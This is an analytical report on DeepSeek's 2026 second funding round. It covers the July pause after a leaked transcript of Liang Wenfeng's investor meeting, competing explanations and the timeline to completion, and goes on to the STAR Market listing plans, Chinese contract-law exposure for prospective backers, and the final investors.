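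The message was easy to find. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) and The Next Web's *DeepSeek founder declares AGI as the goal as $10bn funding round advances* summarised it the same day. Liu's June article added several of the lines that later went viral, including Liang's description of his team as a group of ordinary people and his prediction that a company wanting 5% of the world's economic output from AI would lose to one content with 1%. Liu also reported that Liang's firmest demand of investors was that they not poach his staff. In the transcript, Liang calls keeping the team together DeepSeek's one essential interest.

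Prospective backers of the second round could therefore have known since May that Liang put research before revenue. Neither Liu's article nor the summaries of Bloomberg's May report mention the incoming Nvidia machines, the Huawei allocation, the noncompliant chips or how many months DeepSeek trailed its American rivals. Some investors may have heard these details privately, since quotations had been circulating for weeks, but they were new to most readers. Fan and Li mentioned the reliance on Nvidia and the gap with the United States when they described the viral posts on 25 July.

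## How far Liang's frustration explains the pause

According to Fan and Li, Bloomberg's sources said the suspension "stemmed in part" from Liang's frustration at what was appearing online about his remarks in the first round. The sources named no other cause and did not say how much the frustration mattered. On their account, DeepSeek might have signed that week if the transcript had never spread, or it might have waited anyway for other reasons, with Liang's frustration adding to them.

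It's also unclear what exactly frustrated him. He may have resented the exposure of things he really said, or thought the online versions misrepresented him. Whether the transcript was accurate matters little to this question, because a distorted account could have annoyed him just as much.

### Four claims behind the explanation

The explanation holds only if all of these are true:

1. Liang's remarks spread widely before DeepSeek told investors to wait.
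2. This frustrated him.
3. He could stop the signing on his own.
4. He did so partly because he was frustrated.

On the evening of 23 July, 李 and 温 (2026) wrote in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* that the transcript had been all over the Chinese internet for two days. Nobody has reported which day DeepSeek notified investors of the pause. Fan and Li's opening sentence puts it "days after" the comments went viral, which suggests Friday 24 or Saturday 25 July. If DeepSeek had called investors on Monday 20 or Tuesday 21 July, the full transcript could hardly have triggered the pause. Earlier leaks might have, since Liang's sayings had reportedly been going around for a month, and the PDF that 姚 examined has a compilation date of 16 July.

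The only evidence that Liang was frustrated comes from Bloomberg's anonymous sources, and an investor who received the call might have been repeating someone else's guess. The claim is plausible, since the host of the May meeting had asked investors not to share numbers or screen recordings, and Liang is so private that, as 姚 noted, even published photographs of him are scarce. But neither fact shows how he felt that week.

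Liang's power to stop the deal is much less in doubt. TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) cites company records showing that he held 100% of the votes before the first round, and the prospective backers had no signed agreement to hold him to. This shows that he could have acted out of frustration alone, without having to justify it to a board, but not that he did.

Bloomberg's sources are also the only direct evidence that he acted on the frustration, and someone inside DeepSeek contradicted them. In Sina Tech's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？内部人士：不可信* (2026), the insider who dismissed most outside information was responding to a market rumour about the leak, which they called "not credible". But the rumour went well beyond Bloomberg's report. It claimed that Liang had ordered his team to reassess how it disclosed information and dealt with investors, and suggested that work on the stock market listing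 might stop as well. If the insider knew those parts were wrong, they could dismiss the whole rumour and still accept that Liang had put off the signing because he was annoyed. The insider also had a reason to play down trouble in a deal that DeepSeek still hoped to complete. Even so, this is the only reported comment on the cause from within the company, and it deserves some weight because Bloomberg's sources are just as anonymous.

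Alternatively, DeepSeek may have used Liang's frustration over the leak as an excuse to hide another problem, such as a late product or an unfinished contract. That would be an odd excuse, though, because DeepSeek could have said that the documents needed more time without drawing more attention to the transcript.

### Anger, a leaker or a quieter moment

If the publicity did lead to the pause, Liang may have acted in anger at a breach of trust. He may have wanted time to find the leaker and keep that person's firm out of the round. Or he may have thought it unwise to sign a deal of this size while so many people were scrutinizing his remarks. These motives could overlap, but they would affect investors waiting to sign differently. A pause made in anger would probably end once he calmed down, but an investor he suspected of the leak might never be allowed into the round.

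Fan and Li's sources said that online reports had frustrated Liang, but they did not say that he blamed investors. The claim that he was unhappy with investors for leaking internal documents appears in the headline of 凤凰网's *梁文锋不满投资人泄露内部文件，DeepSeek新一轮融资或暂停* (2026). The article cites Bloomberg for his displeasure, but Bloomberg did not identify the leaker as an investor. An investor is a natural guess because the meeting was for investors, but a DeepSeek employee on the call could also have recorded it.

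Liang would have had a practical reason to look for the leaker. The recording probably came from someone at the May meeting, and according to 财经, the candidates for the second round included firms that had sought a place in the first. The leaker might therefore have worked for one of the firms about to sign. Liang had already asked to check every limited partner in the first round, so more screening would have been in character.

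But no outlet appears to have reported that DeepSeek searched for the leaker or dropped anyone over the leak. The closest is a supposed review of disclosure and investor communications, which, even if it happened, would be a tightening of procedures rather than a search for the leaker. 凤凰网 stated the review as fact without giving a source, and Fan and Li's article doesn't mention it. Sina Tech described it as a rumour about an hour later, in very similar words, so the two probably drew on the same text.

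DeepSeek may have kept the restart from some institutions to exclude suspects, or it may simply have called its favourite investors first. It is unlikely to have excluded many first-round investors. Tencent Tech's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026) lists Tencent, CATL and four of the first round's investment firms among those putting in more money.

The case for caution comes mainly from 财经, whose sources in the deal said that both DeepSeek and the investors negotiating with it hoped to keep a low profile after the restart. This report doesn't depend on Bloomberg's sources, but it describes what the two sides wanted in August, when the pause had become international news. They may have learned from the pause to keep quiet, in which case their wish for a low profile explains little about why Liang stopped in July. The investors also had a clear reason to keep quiet, since they had just seen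 what might happen when Liang was annoyed.

Bloomberg's sources support the claim that Liang was frustrated with the publicity, and 财经's sources support a later wish to avoid more of it. No source supports a search for a leaker, which is an inference. The short delay could reflect either anger or caution, because tempers and public attention both tend to cool within a couple of weeks.

### Causes that no source links to the pause

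Frustration may have been only part of the reason for the pause. Journalists reported on several other pressures DeepSeek faced in July, but none of their sources linked any of these to the pause.

The delay of DeepSeek's V4 model fits the timing of the pause best. DeepSeek had released preview versions in April. According to 财经, it planned to release the official version in mid-July but released nothing until 31 July, when it opened a public test of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models. The larger V4-Pro still had no release date. An investor close to DeepSeek told 财经 in late July that the company was under considerable pressure in training its new model. DeepSeek stopped signing agreements after it had missed the mid-July date, and talks had resumed within a week of the V4-Flash release.

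DeepSeek might well have preferred to sign after a successful release. Its rival Moonshot had just benefited from one, according to 财经. People with allocations in Moonshot's funding round had spent days failing to find a buyer, but after the company released Kimi K3, those allocations were in demand and some sellers of existing shares raised their prices. DeepSeek's official V4-Flash was also well received. It did far better than its preview version on many tests and scored 50 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind the leading Chinese model that 财经 named for comparison.

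This explanation has two problems. DeepSeek already had more willing investors than it could accept, so it didn't need a release to attract them. And if it had been waiting for a better bargaining position, it would probably have asked for a higher price afterwards, but the valuation was about the same. A simpler version is that Liang was busy. Tencent Tech put DeepSeek's staff at only about 300, and a founder trying to get a late model out might have put off the paperwork for a week. That is speculation, but it is consistent with the unchanged price.

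Political trouble is harder to assess, because officials could have raised concerns in private. Liang's remark about "noncompliant" Nvidia cards could plausibly have worried Washington, and his comments on China's lag might have irritated Beijing. The OECD's *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026) claims that the leak set off scrutiny in both countries, and treats it as established that DeepSeek bought the chips illegally. It is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, and the OECD notes that it does not represent its official views. The transcript supports neither claim. In it, Liang says that DeepSeek can buy such cards, which is not an admission that it broke the law.

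Events in China suggest that officials were not seriously displeased. The Hangzhou city news site published 林's article about the meeting on the morning of 24 July, probably within a day or so of the pause. Tencent Tech reported that the state AI fund planned to invest again, and TMTPost reported that state-owned capital supplied 27% of the completed round. Beijing could still have asked Liang to be more discreet, but it evidently did not want to stop the deal.

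American export controls could have caused a shorter delay. A prospective backer's lawyers might have wanted to ask about the noncompliant cards before their client signed, and DeepSeek might have needed a week or two to answer. No source reports that anyone asked. This also would not explain why Bloomberg's sources described DeepSeek as holding back the investors, since the investors would have been the ones who wanted more time.

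A more ordinary explanation is that DeepSeek was preparing for its STAR Market listing. Tencent Tech reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had adjusted its ownership structure and lock-up rules during the second round to suit the exchange's requirements. New investors might have to hold their shares for three years, compared with five in the first round. When terms like these change, lawyers have to rewrite the contracts before anyone can sign. If DeepSeek was making the changes in late July, they could explain the whole delay. But Tencent Tech did not date the changes or connect them to the pause.

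A listing could also have made Liang more cautious about the leak. Once a company sells shares to the public, it is expected to tell all its investors the same things, so a founder's private forecasts to a select group become awkward. In that case, the listing and the publicity would be parts of the same explanation for the pause.

Bargaining over the price is the weakest of these explanations, since DeepSeek resumed at about the same valuation, 500 billion yuan. TMTPost reported that the completed round raised 105.5 billion at a valuation of 615.5 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the pre-money valuation was 510 billion, so the price had hardly moved in three months. The amount raised was about twice the 50 billion planned in August, but TMTPost attributed the increase to more expensive Nvidia servers and DeepSeek's desire for reserves in case the AI boom collapsed.

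High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, also had a bad July. *DeepSeek重启融资，三年市值对齐腾讯？*, a commentary on TMTPost by 字母AI (2026), reported that nine of its funds each lost more than 20% that month, wiping out nearly all their gains from the first half of the year. The commentary raised the possibility that DeepSeek increased its prices in August to cover the losses, but offered no evidence. The losses would have been a reason to take investors' money sooner, so they don't explain the pause well unless dealing with them took up Liang's time.

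Bloomberg reported that the pause was due "in part" to Liang's frustration. The delayed model and the changes to the contracts are the most credible other causes, because either could briefly delay a signing without changing the price. Frustration still has stronger support, because people close to the deal gave it as a reason.

### Leaks that did not stop the round

If Liang paused the round because confidential information had leaked, the many later leaks should have frustrated him again. For example, the 财经 article that reported the wish for a low profile also gave the restarted round's size, price and planned signing time, all from people involved in the deal.

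Two days later, 字母AI described marketing documents for a 300 million yuan fund that claimed it would invest in DeepSeek. The manager, a small Fuzhou firm that had specialised in medical investments, wanted an upfront fee of 10%. Many people online dismissed the documents as fake because they put DeepSeek's coding ability only 0.3% behind Anthropic's best model. Then Cui Tianyi, who leads a product team at DeepSeek, pointed out publicly that the number roughly matched a comparison in the company's own V4 paper. This made the documents look more credible, though it did not show that the fund had an allocation. They used the pre-pause valuation of $71 billion, so they may date from July.

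A more serious leak followed on 26 August, when The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gave DeepSeek's revenue for January to July as about 475 million yuan. The Information appears to have published the figures first. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese summary from the same day, credits it with the rest of them too:

| | January–July 2026 | All of 2025 |
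|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 475 million yuan | about a tenth of that |
| Net loss | 715 million yuan | 935 million yuan |
| Spending on AI infrastructure | 11 billion yuan | 1.2 billion yuan |

DeepSeek's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its services, was 44.6% overall and 82.9% on the access it sells to developers.

Later reports made it less clear where the numbers came from. 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%* attributed the loss figure to Bloomberg. Bloomberg may have had its own source, or 张 may have misattributed the figure. On 4 September, 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) put the revenue and spending figures directly after Caijing's news of the round, so a reader could easily think Caijing had uncovered them. It added that DeepSeek had not confirmed the figures.

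The loss looks small compared with 11 billion yuan of spending, since revenue and the loss together imply total costs of about 1.2 billion yuan. Unless DeepSeek had large income from elsewhere, it must have treated most of the 11 billion as equipment or prepaid rent, which it will expense over the following years. The revenue is also hard to reconcile with The Information's July report of $400 million to $500 million a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would earn at least $33 million a month, nearly half of what it reportedly earned in all seven months. Either sales had just risen very steeply, or someone had projected the annual figure from a few good weeks.

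The figures may have come from a document for investors, but there's no direct evidence. The Information cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances, and neither 智东西 nor 张 mentions a document. First-round investors were entitled to privileged financial information, and prospective backers would normally expect to see recent results. Bankers working on the listing and DeepSeek's own staff could also have known the numbers. The figures run to the end of July, so DeepSeek could not have had them complete before August. Someone therefore passed them on after the pause, when everyone involved knew how Liang had reportedly reacted to the last leak.

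Liang didn't stop the round this time, or after the next leak. On 24 September The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, and its title indicates that DeepSeek was by then completing the deal. Leaks before July had not stopped DeepSeek's fundraising either. On 22 May Bloomberg reported what DeepSeek's managers were telling investors, and the first round closed in June. On 18 June Liu described the May meeting, and DeepSeek opened the second round within a month. The press had reported the price and size of that round by 15 July, and some investors still expected to sign.

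Of all these leaks, only the transcript coincided with a pause, so publicity alone does not explain it. The transcript differed mainly in giving hours of Liang's own words, including his remarks about chips. The other leaks were summaries and numbers, and some of the numbers were favorable to DeepSeek. 智东西 thought the revenue growth could help the company in talks with investors. Liang may mind the exposure of his private conversations more than that of his company's accounts, which would fit Bloomberg's explanation.

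He may also have decided that pausing didn't work. It had not stopped people from talking, and waiting was becoming expensive because DeepSeek wanted to spend its money on chips. TMTPost reported that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million yuan to about 19 million by the time the round closed.

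## How long the delay lasted

DeepSeek had reopened the second round by 5 August, about two weeks after stopping it, but no outlet reported the round complete until late October. The fullest account of those months is *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026), an article by 动察Beating, a Chinese business account on WeChat. *DeepSeek，千亿融资追踪，LP称仍在动态变化* (2026), from 科创板日报, a newspaper that covers the STAR Market, describes the end of that period. The dates in the table are when each outlet published, except for 6 October, which 动察Beating reported later.

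| Date (2026) | Reported state of the round | Size (billion yuan) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Signing suspended | at least 10 | Fan and Li |
| 5 August | Talks reopened, signing planned for late August | 50 | 财经 |
| 27 August | Near its end | 50 | 财经 |
| 9 September | Near its end | 50 | 金融界 |
| 24 September | DeepSeek finalising the deal | about 50 | The Information |
| 6 October | Most of the money secured | at least 80 | 动察Beating |
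| 13 October | Completion expected soon | about 100 | 科创板日报 |
| 22 October | Complete | about 100 | 动察Beating |
| 30 October | Complete | 105.5 | TMTPost |
| 19 November | New shareholder in the register since 17 November | about 105.5 | TMTPost |

### Eleven days between two reports

Bloomberg reported the pause on 25 July and 财经 reported the restart 11 days later, on 5 August, but the pause itself may have been shorter or longer. DeepSeek probably told investors sometime between 20 and 25 July to wait. 财经's sources said talks had already resumed but gave no date, and 动察Beating later put the restart in early August. The pause could therefore have lasted anywhere from 7 days (25 July to 1 August) to 16 days (20 July to 5 August).

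For the institutions that never heard about the restart, the pause simply went on.

Talks had reopened by 5 August, but the deal's terms and timing were not final, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026).

### Signing slips by a month

Before the pause, some investors expected to sign by about the end of July. After it, DeepSeek planned to sign in late August, roughly four weeks later. The pause accounts for only part of that delay. If DeepSeek had resumed with the same contracts, the investors who had been days from signing could have signed by mid-August.

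The schedule may have slipped less than the two reports suggest. Bloomberg's sources described investors who were due to sign early, while 财经's sources gave a date for the whole round, and DeepSeek may always have planned to sign with some investors before others. If the schedule did slip, DeepSeek probably had more to settle in August than in July, either with new investors or in the contracts.

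### Two more months to completion

No outlet appears to have reported that anyone signed in late August. Several participants told 财经 on 27 August that the round was near its end, but the first reports of completion came eight weeks later. The participants may have been optimistic. Some may also have had an interest in saying so, because a fund still collecting money can hurry its own investors by telling them the deal is about to close.

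Several newsrooms reported on 22 October that the second round was complete. 动察Beating attributes this to Bloomberg, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) to The Wall Street Journal, and 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) to The Information. But that evening, Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) cited a Shanghai Securities News report that Tencent and CATL were still prospective investors and that the round might be final within days.

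Shanghai Securities News may have had older information, or the reports may describe different steps. Someone who has signed an agreement may call a round complete before the money arrives. 红星资本局 wrote on 19 November, in *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026), that the round had closed "recently" (近日), which could mean it closed weeks after the October reports. But it published this just after the register changed, and may have mistaken the registration for the closing.

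动察Beating dates the first round's signing to the end of May and its closing to 16 June, and the new shareholders appeared in the register in July. In the second round, registration came 26 days after the reports of completion, close to the gap between closing and registration in the first. DeepSeek therefore probably did close the second round around 22 October, though no public document gives the date.

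The last delay was about five weeks, assuming closing would have followed signing by two and a half weeks, as it did in the first round. On that schedule, DeepSeek would have closed in mid-September if it had signed in late August as planned. Counting from late August to 22 October gives about two months, but that compares a planned signing with a reported completion.

### What held it up

The best-documented obstacle was the contracts. A participant told 财经 for its 27 August article that DeepSeek was reworking the structure and the lock-up to suit the STAR Market, so these changes were under way in the month of the planned signing. First-round investors were also negotiating amendments to their own terms, which meant DeepSeek had to satisfy two groups of investors at once. The state AI fund had not yet decided how much to invest. 财经 did not say that any of this would delay the signing, but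 it seems unlikely that everyone could have signed while the terms were still open.

DeepSeek then enlarged the round, which helps explain the delay in October but not in September. On 24 September, The Information was still reporting $7.5 billion, or about 50 billion yuan, in its headline. Unless DeepSeek had been privately discussing a larger round for some time, it was already about a month behind schedule when it raised the target.

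The larger round depended on funds that still had to raise the money. 科创板日报 reported that several large funds were raising money, adding capital or registering around mid-September, though it had not fully verified which of them would invest in DeepSeek. Listed companies were joining new funds run by DeepSeek's backers, according to 动察Beating, which reported that the question-and-answer site Zhihu planned to put in 1.5 billion yuan and a maker of furnishing fabrics had put in 50 million. On 22 October the games company Perfect World disclosed that two funds it had joined, run by Monolith and Shixiang, had finished raising 7.52 billion and 3.65 billion yuan. Other news outlets reported the same day that the round was complete. The funds may have had some of the cash earlier, but DeepSeek would have struggled to close at the final size much before then. It also screened the investors behind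 the funds, so each new fund meant more checks.

State-owned companies may have lengthened the delay. They supplied 27% of the money, and 智东西 lists individual investments of 2 billion to 8 billion yuan from groups such as China Mobile and China Telecom. Neither company was among the new investors 财经 named in August, so they may have joined late. Large state companies usually need several layers of approval for an investment of that size, though no source reports that this delayed DeepSeek's fundraising.

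None of these accounts attributes the later delay to the pause. 动察Beating covers the whole period, including the pause, without connecting the two. There is some evidence that the new contract terms and the larger target caused the delay, and both would have taken time even if Liang had kept signing in July.

The pause may still have contributed indirectly to the late finish, because it left the round open and DeepSeek could then enlarge it in October. If investors had signed in late July, DeepSeek might well have closed a smaller round in August and then needed a third one to raise the rest, though this is speculation.

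### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

动察Beating reports that the target rose from 10 billion yuan to 50 billion, then 80 billion and finally 100 billion, which it calls ten times the original goal. This exaggerates the growth, because the 10 billion was only a minimum and other July reports already gave 50 billion. TMTPost, relaying the business newspaper 21财经, also starts from 50 billion and reports two increases. DeepSeek therefore seems to have resumed fundraising after the pause with about the same target and doubled it two months later.

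科创板日报 wrote on 13 October that the doubling had taken less than half a month, and that old and new shareholders were each due to supply about half of the money. An investor in one of the participating funds told the newspaper that the reports were broadly right but that the deal was still changing. DeepSeek's press office declined to comment.

Sources disagree about why DeepSeek wanted to raise more money. The Wall Street Journal, as reported by TechNode, and 21财经 both credited strong investor demand. The Information pointed to more expensive Nvidia servers and the risk of an AI bust. These explanations are compatible, since demand made a larger round possible, while server prices and the risk of a bust gave DeepSeek a reason to want one. A banker who spoke to 科创板日报 combined the two, saying that a larger round let in investors who had missed the first one and meant DeepSeek would have to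 raise money less often.

Server prices alone can't account for the doubling. Fifty billion yuan buys about 3,300 of the eight-chip servers at 15 million yuan each. The same number costs about 63 billion yuan at 19 million each, which leaves more than 40 billion yuan of the final sum unexplained.

DeepSeek's plans to buy Huawei chips could account for much of this. 动察Beating reports that news emerged in early September of a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, and that Huawei raised the price of a chip that month to more than 250,000 yuan. At that price, the chips alone would cost at least 40 billion yuan. But Huawei could at first supply only about a tenth of them, so DeepSeek did not need all of the money at once. No source links the purchase to the larger target.

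The experience of DeepSeek's listed rivals makes the fear of a collapse more believable. Shares in Zhipu, which trades in Hong Kong, fell 84% from a peak of HK$2,980 on 22 June to a close of HK$484.80 on 20 October. 智东西, summarising The Information, attributes part of the decline to early investors selling once their lock-ups ended. Such a fall gave a founder good reason to take investors' money while they were still offering it.

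The 105.5 billion yuan reported on 30 October was probably a more exact figure for the same deal, not another increase. The register supports this. Most of the new investors hold their stakes through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, and 科创板日报 found that Tencent owns 9.57% of it. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan, so the partnership should have taken in about 104.5 billion in total. The state AI fund reportedly invested another 1 billion, which would bring the total to about 105.5 billion. The new shares in the register make up 17.4% of DeepSeek, which implies a pre-money valuation of almost exactly 500 billion yuan, so DeepSeek doubled the round without raising the price.

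### The stock market listing

DeepSeek was already preparing to list when it paused the round. *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, published by 钛媒体 on 15 July, relayed foreign reports that the company was talking to accountants and banks and wanted its accounts ready by the end of December. According to those reports, it would file in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when the accounts were finished, and list in 2027.

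The Shanghai exchange had just made this easier. On 17 June it published guidance for developers of large AI models that want to list under a STAR Market standard that requires neither profits nor large sales. According to 钛媒体, an applicant must have at least one model in large-scale use and must disclose figures such as its number of users and how often customers call its models.

DeepSeek's listing timetable looked the same after the pause. PANews, summarizing Bloomberg's report on 25 July, still said DeepSeek could file as early as 2026. A month later, 财经 reported that DeepSeek had hired several investment banks, planned to file by the end of the year at the earliest and was aiming to list in 2027.

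Preparations for a listing moved ahead in September. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), two people told Reuters that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities, a large Chinese brokerage, and wanted to begin the listing process before the end of the year. The size, valuation and date were undecided. 金融界 reported that CITIC had started due diligence, a detailed check of the company's business and accounts, but had not signed a formal tutoring agreement. Chinese companies go through tutoring before they apply to list, and during it a securities firm prepares the company and its managers for the rules for listed companies.

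That month DeepSeek also hired a chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. 动察Beating wrote that Yan was responsible for both closing the second round and preparing the listing. Work on one could therefore have affected the other, though no source says that either delayed the other.

Reports since then have given slightly different dates. 科创板日报 wrote on 13 October that outsiders expected DeepSeek to reorganise its business after the round and move ahead with the listing in early 2027. On 22 October The Wall Street Journal reported faster preparations for a possible listing in early 2027, while 动察Beating still reported that DeepSeek would file at the end of 2026 at the earliest. On 19 November 科创板日报 reported a plan to start the listing process before the end of the year.

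Some of the disagreement comes from the word "process", which could refer to tutoring or to the application. If DeepSeek begins tutoring in December and files in the spring, it will have started in 2026 and could still list in 2027. A listing in the first weeks of 2027 would be much harder.

By early December 2026, no outlet appears to have reported a formal filing to list or the start of pre-listing tutoring. Tutoring in China normally takes at least three months, so DeepSeek is unlikely to file in 2026 unless tutoring began unreported. DeepSeek must also become a joint-stock company before it can list, and the November register entry shows it as a limited liability company.

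The pause is unlikely to have moved this timetable. As of July, the filing date depended on accounts due at the end of December, almost five months after DeepSeek reopened the round. The later delays were longer and could have mattered more, because a company normally wants its shareholder list settled before it files. But the new shareholders were in the register by 17 November, six weeks before the accounts were due.

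The listing probably delayed the round more than the round delayed the listing, because DeepSeek was rewriting its contracts in August due to the STAR Market's rules. Those rules could also delay the filing. 钛媒体 pointed out in July that DeepSeek would have to explain to regulators how investors' interests in Liang's partnership would become ordinary shares in a listed company. In November DeepSeek added a second partnership with 31 new investors, whose interests it will also have to explain.

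## What the pause meant for prospective backers

When DeepSeek told investors in late July that signing would have to wait, they had no contract with the company, no enforceable allocation and no restart date. Fan and Li's sources said only that DeepSeek might resume fundraising later. Investors who had expected to sign that week could wait or put their money elsewhere, but they had little basis for a legal complaint.

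Under Article 490 of the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), a written contract forms when all the parties have signed or stamped it, or earlier if one side has performed its main obligation and the other has accepted. A backer whose early payment DeepSeek had accepted might therefore have had a contract without a signature, but no outlet reported such a payment.

Article 495 could also have helped a backer. Under it, a letter of subscription or reservation in which two parties agree to sign a contract within a set period is a binding preliminary contract, and a party that then refuses to sign is liable for breach. A term sheet with a firm promise to sign by the end of July might have qualified. But Fan and Li's sources described the backers' expectations, which are weaker than a promise, and DeepSeek had so many willing investors that it had little reason to make one.

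### Good faith and confidentiality

Article 500 covers negotiations that never reach a contract. A party must compensate the other side for its losses if it only pretended to want a deal and negotiated maliciously, if it deliberately hid important facts or gave false information, or if it breached good faith in some other way.

It would be hard to argue that DeepSeek had only pretended to negotiate, because it reopened talks within about two weeks and went on to sell shares to nearly 30 investors. A fund might have had a stronger case for concealment if DeepSeek had decided in mid-July to stop talks but let the fund keep paying lawyers and collecting money from its own investors, though no reports suggest this happened. Even a successful claimant would usually recover only its wasted costs, not the profit it had hoped to make on the shares.

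Article 501 protects confidential information that the parties learn while negotiating, whether or not they end up signing. This mostly favored DeepSeek, which had more secrets to protect. An investor who recorded the May meeting and passed on Liang's chip numbers could be liable under it, but DeepSeek would have to identify that person and prove a loss. Proving a loss would be difficult because Liang himself had chosen to pause the round and later raised twice as much at about the same price. Other backers could not have used Article 501 against the leaker over the delay, because it makes a party liable only to the other side in its own negotiation.

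No outlet appears to have reported that a backer or DeepSeek brought a claim under either article. An investor who sued would presumably have given up any chance of an allocation, and investors had little leverage even over ordinary terms. A person familiar with the deal told 科创板日报 that some investors asked their fund managers to seek better conditions, and that almost all of them were told there was no room to negotiate. DeepSeek also gave participants few documents about itself.

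### Who was waiting

The pause mattered least to first-round shareholders who wanted to invest more, because they already owned part of DeepSeek and had priority in later rounds. DeepSeek seems to have honored this priority, since someone close to the deal told 科创板日报 that first-round institutions could get allocations first.

Investors who had missed the first round had more to worry about because they had no such right. Some had already tried hard to get in. 动察Beating reports that one paid 5 million yuan to a go-between who claimed to be close to Liang, travelled to Hangzhou three times without meeting him, and eventually got the money back. A state-backed fund that wanted to invest 3 billion yuan approached a High-Flyer executive through an intermediary, received a company email address, and then heard nothing. The second round, which might not resume, could have been their last chance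 to buy before the listing.

Newcomers had to show they could be useful. Several participants told 财经 in August that Liang now preferred industrial investors, especially large ones that could help DeepSeek with its supplies or customers. A contact handling allocations asked one state fund's manager to write a paragraph on what his institution could do for the company. Some industrial firms had to invest through a venture firm's fund even after DeepSeek had accepted them.

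Some firms had still heard nothing about the restart in early August, according to 财经. They may have invested later, when DeepSeek doubled the size of the round.

### Moonshot AI as the alternative

A backer who didn't want to wait could look at Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. On 23 July, around the time DeepSeek was telling investors to hold off, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot was close to finishing a round at just over $30 billion and would seek more immediately afterwards. Moonshot was reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong within six months, while DeepSeek was aiming for Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest.

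Moonshot was getting expensive quickly. 财经 reported three prices from that summer:

| Moonshot deal | Valuation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of existing shares, before Kimi K3 | $18 billion | |
| Series F round, completed in late July | $31.5 billion | 75% |
| Next round, opened straight afterwards | $50 billion | 59% |

The pause came at a bad time for investors switching from DeepSeek to Moonshot. By the time the notice went out, Moonshot's $31.5 billion round was nearly complete and Kimi K3 had made allocations scarce. Investors who arrived in August would probably have had to pay the $50 billion price, assuming Moonshot got that much. DeepSeek's price hardly moved in the same period, so waiting for it cost investors less than they must have expected in July.

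A Moonshot stake had its own risks. Gordon pointed out that Chinese regulators treat a Hong Kong listing as an overseas one and must approve it, and that approval could be hard to get for a company in a strategic technology. Backers could also have bought shares in Zhipu or MiniMax, which had listed in Hong Kong in January, but Zhipu's shares later fell 84%. No source reports that anyone left DeepSeek's round for a rival.

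### The investors who got in

The fullest account of the final round is The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, based on details the outlet obtained. According to 金融界's summary, nearly 30 investors put in 105.5 billion yuan, giving DeepSeek a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes the valuation as post-money and notes that, as of 20 November, DeepSeek had still not disclosed the amount.

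The register lists 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds most of the new shares, and gives each one's percentage but not the price paid. Three of the 31 are funds linked to the battery maker CATL, so the list fits The Information's count. The table shows the largest investors and those returning from the first round. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for its 9.5653%, or about 1.05 billion for each 1% of the partnership. Most second-round sums in the table are calculated at that rate.

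| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliates | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | none | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | none | 8 |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 |
| China Life affiliate | none | 5 |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | 0.98 |
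| JD.com | 3 | not listed |

The calculated sums match those 智东西 relayed from The Information, including 7.5 billion yuan from Monolith. Most of the others are also round numbers, which suggests that the method works. CATL's total includes money from its chairman, Zeng Yuqun. CITIC Securities is also the brokerage DeepSeek hired to prepare its listing.

Companies that might use DeepSeek's models invested smaller sums, including about 3 billion yuan each from the delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo and the appliance maker Midea. People familiar with the deal told 科创板日报 that some of the internet companies would later work with DeepSeek.

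Returning shareholders supplied about 41 billion yuan, or 39% of the round, less than the half that 科创板日报 had reported on 13 October, when the deal was still changing. Their true share is probably even lower, because the venture firms were investing partly for new clients. Monolith's second-round fund had 13 listed companies behind it, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue. Newcomers therefore got most of the round, even though first-round investors had priority.

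State-owned investors provided about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round. The register shows about 28.7 billion of the 105.5 billion yuan coming from China Mobile, CITIC Securities, the China Life affiliate, China Telecom, the investment bank CICC, the state AI fund and a venture firm linked to the chipmaker SMIC. The first-round figure counts only the state AI fund and leaves out the state investors behind Monolith's first-round fund, so the real increase was somewhat smaller.

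TMTPost also reported that technology companies supplied 41.9% of the second round and venture firms 26.5%, but these figures probably cover both rounds together. Adding the state's 27% share of the second round brings the total to only about 95%. Across both rounds, the state's share is 19%, and Liang's own 20 billion yuan makes up the remaining 13%.

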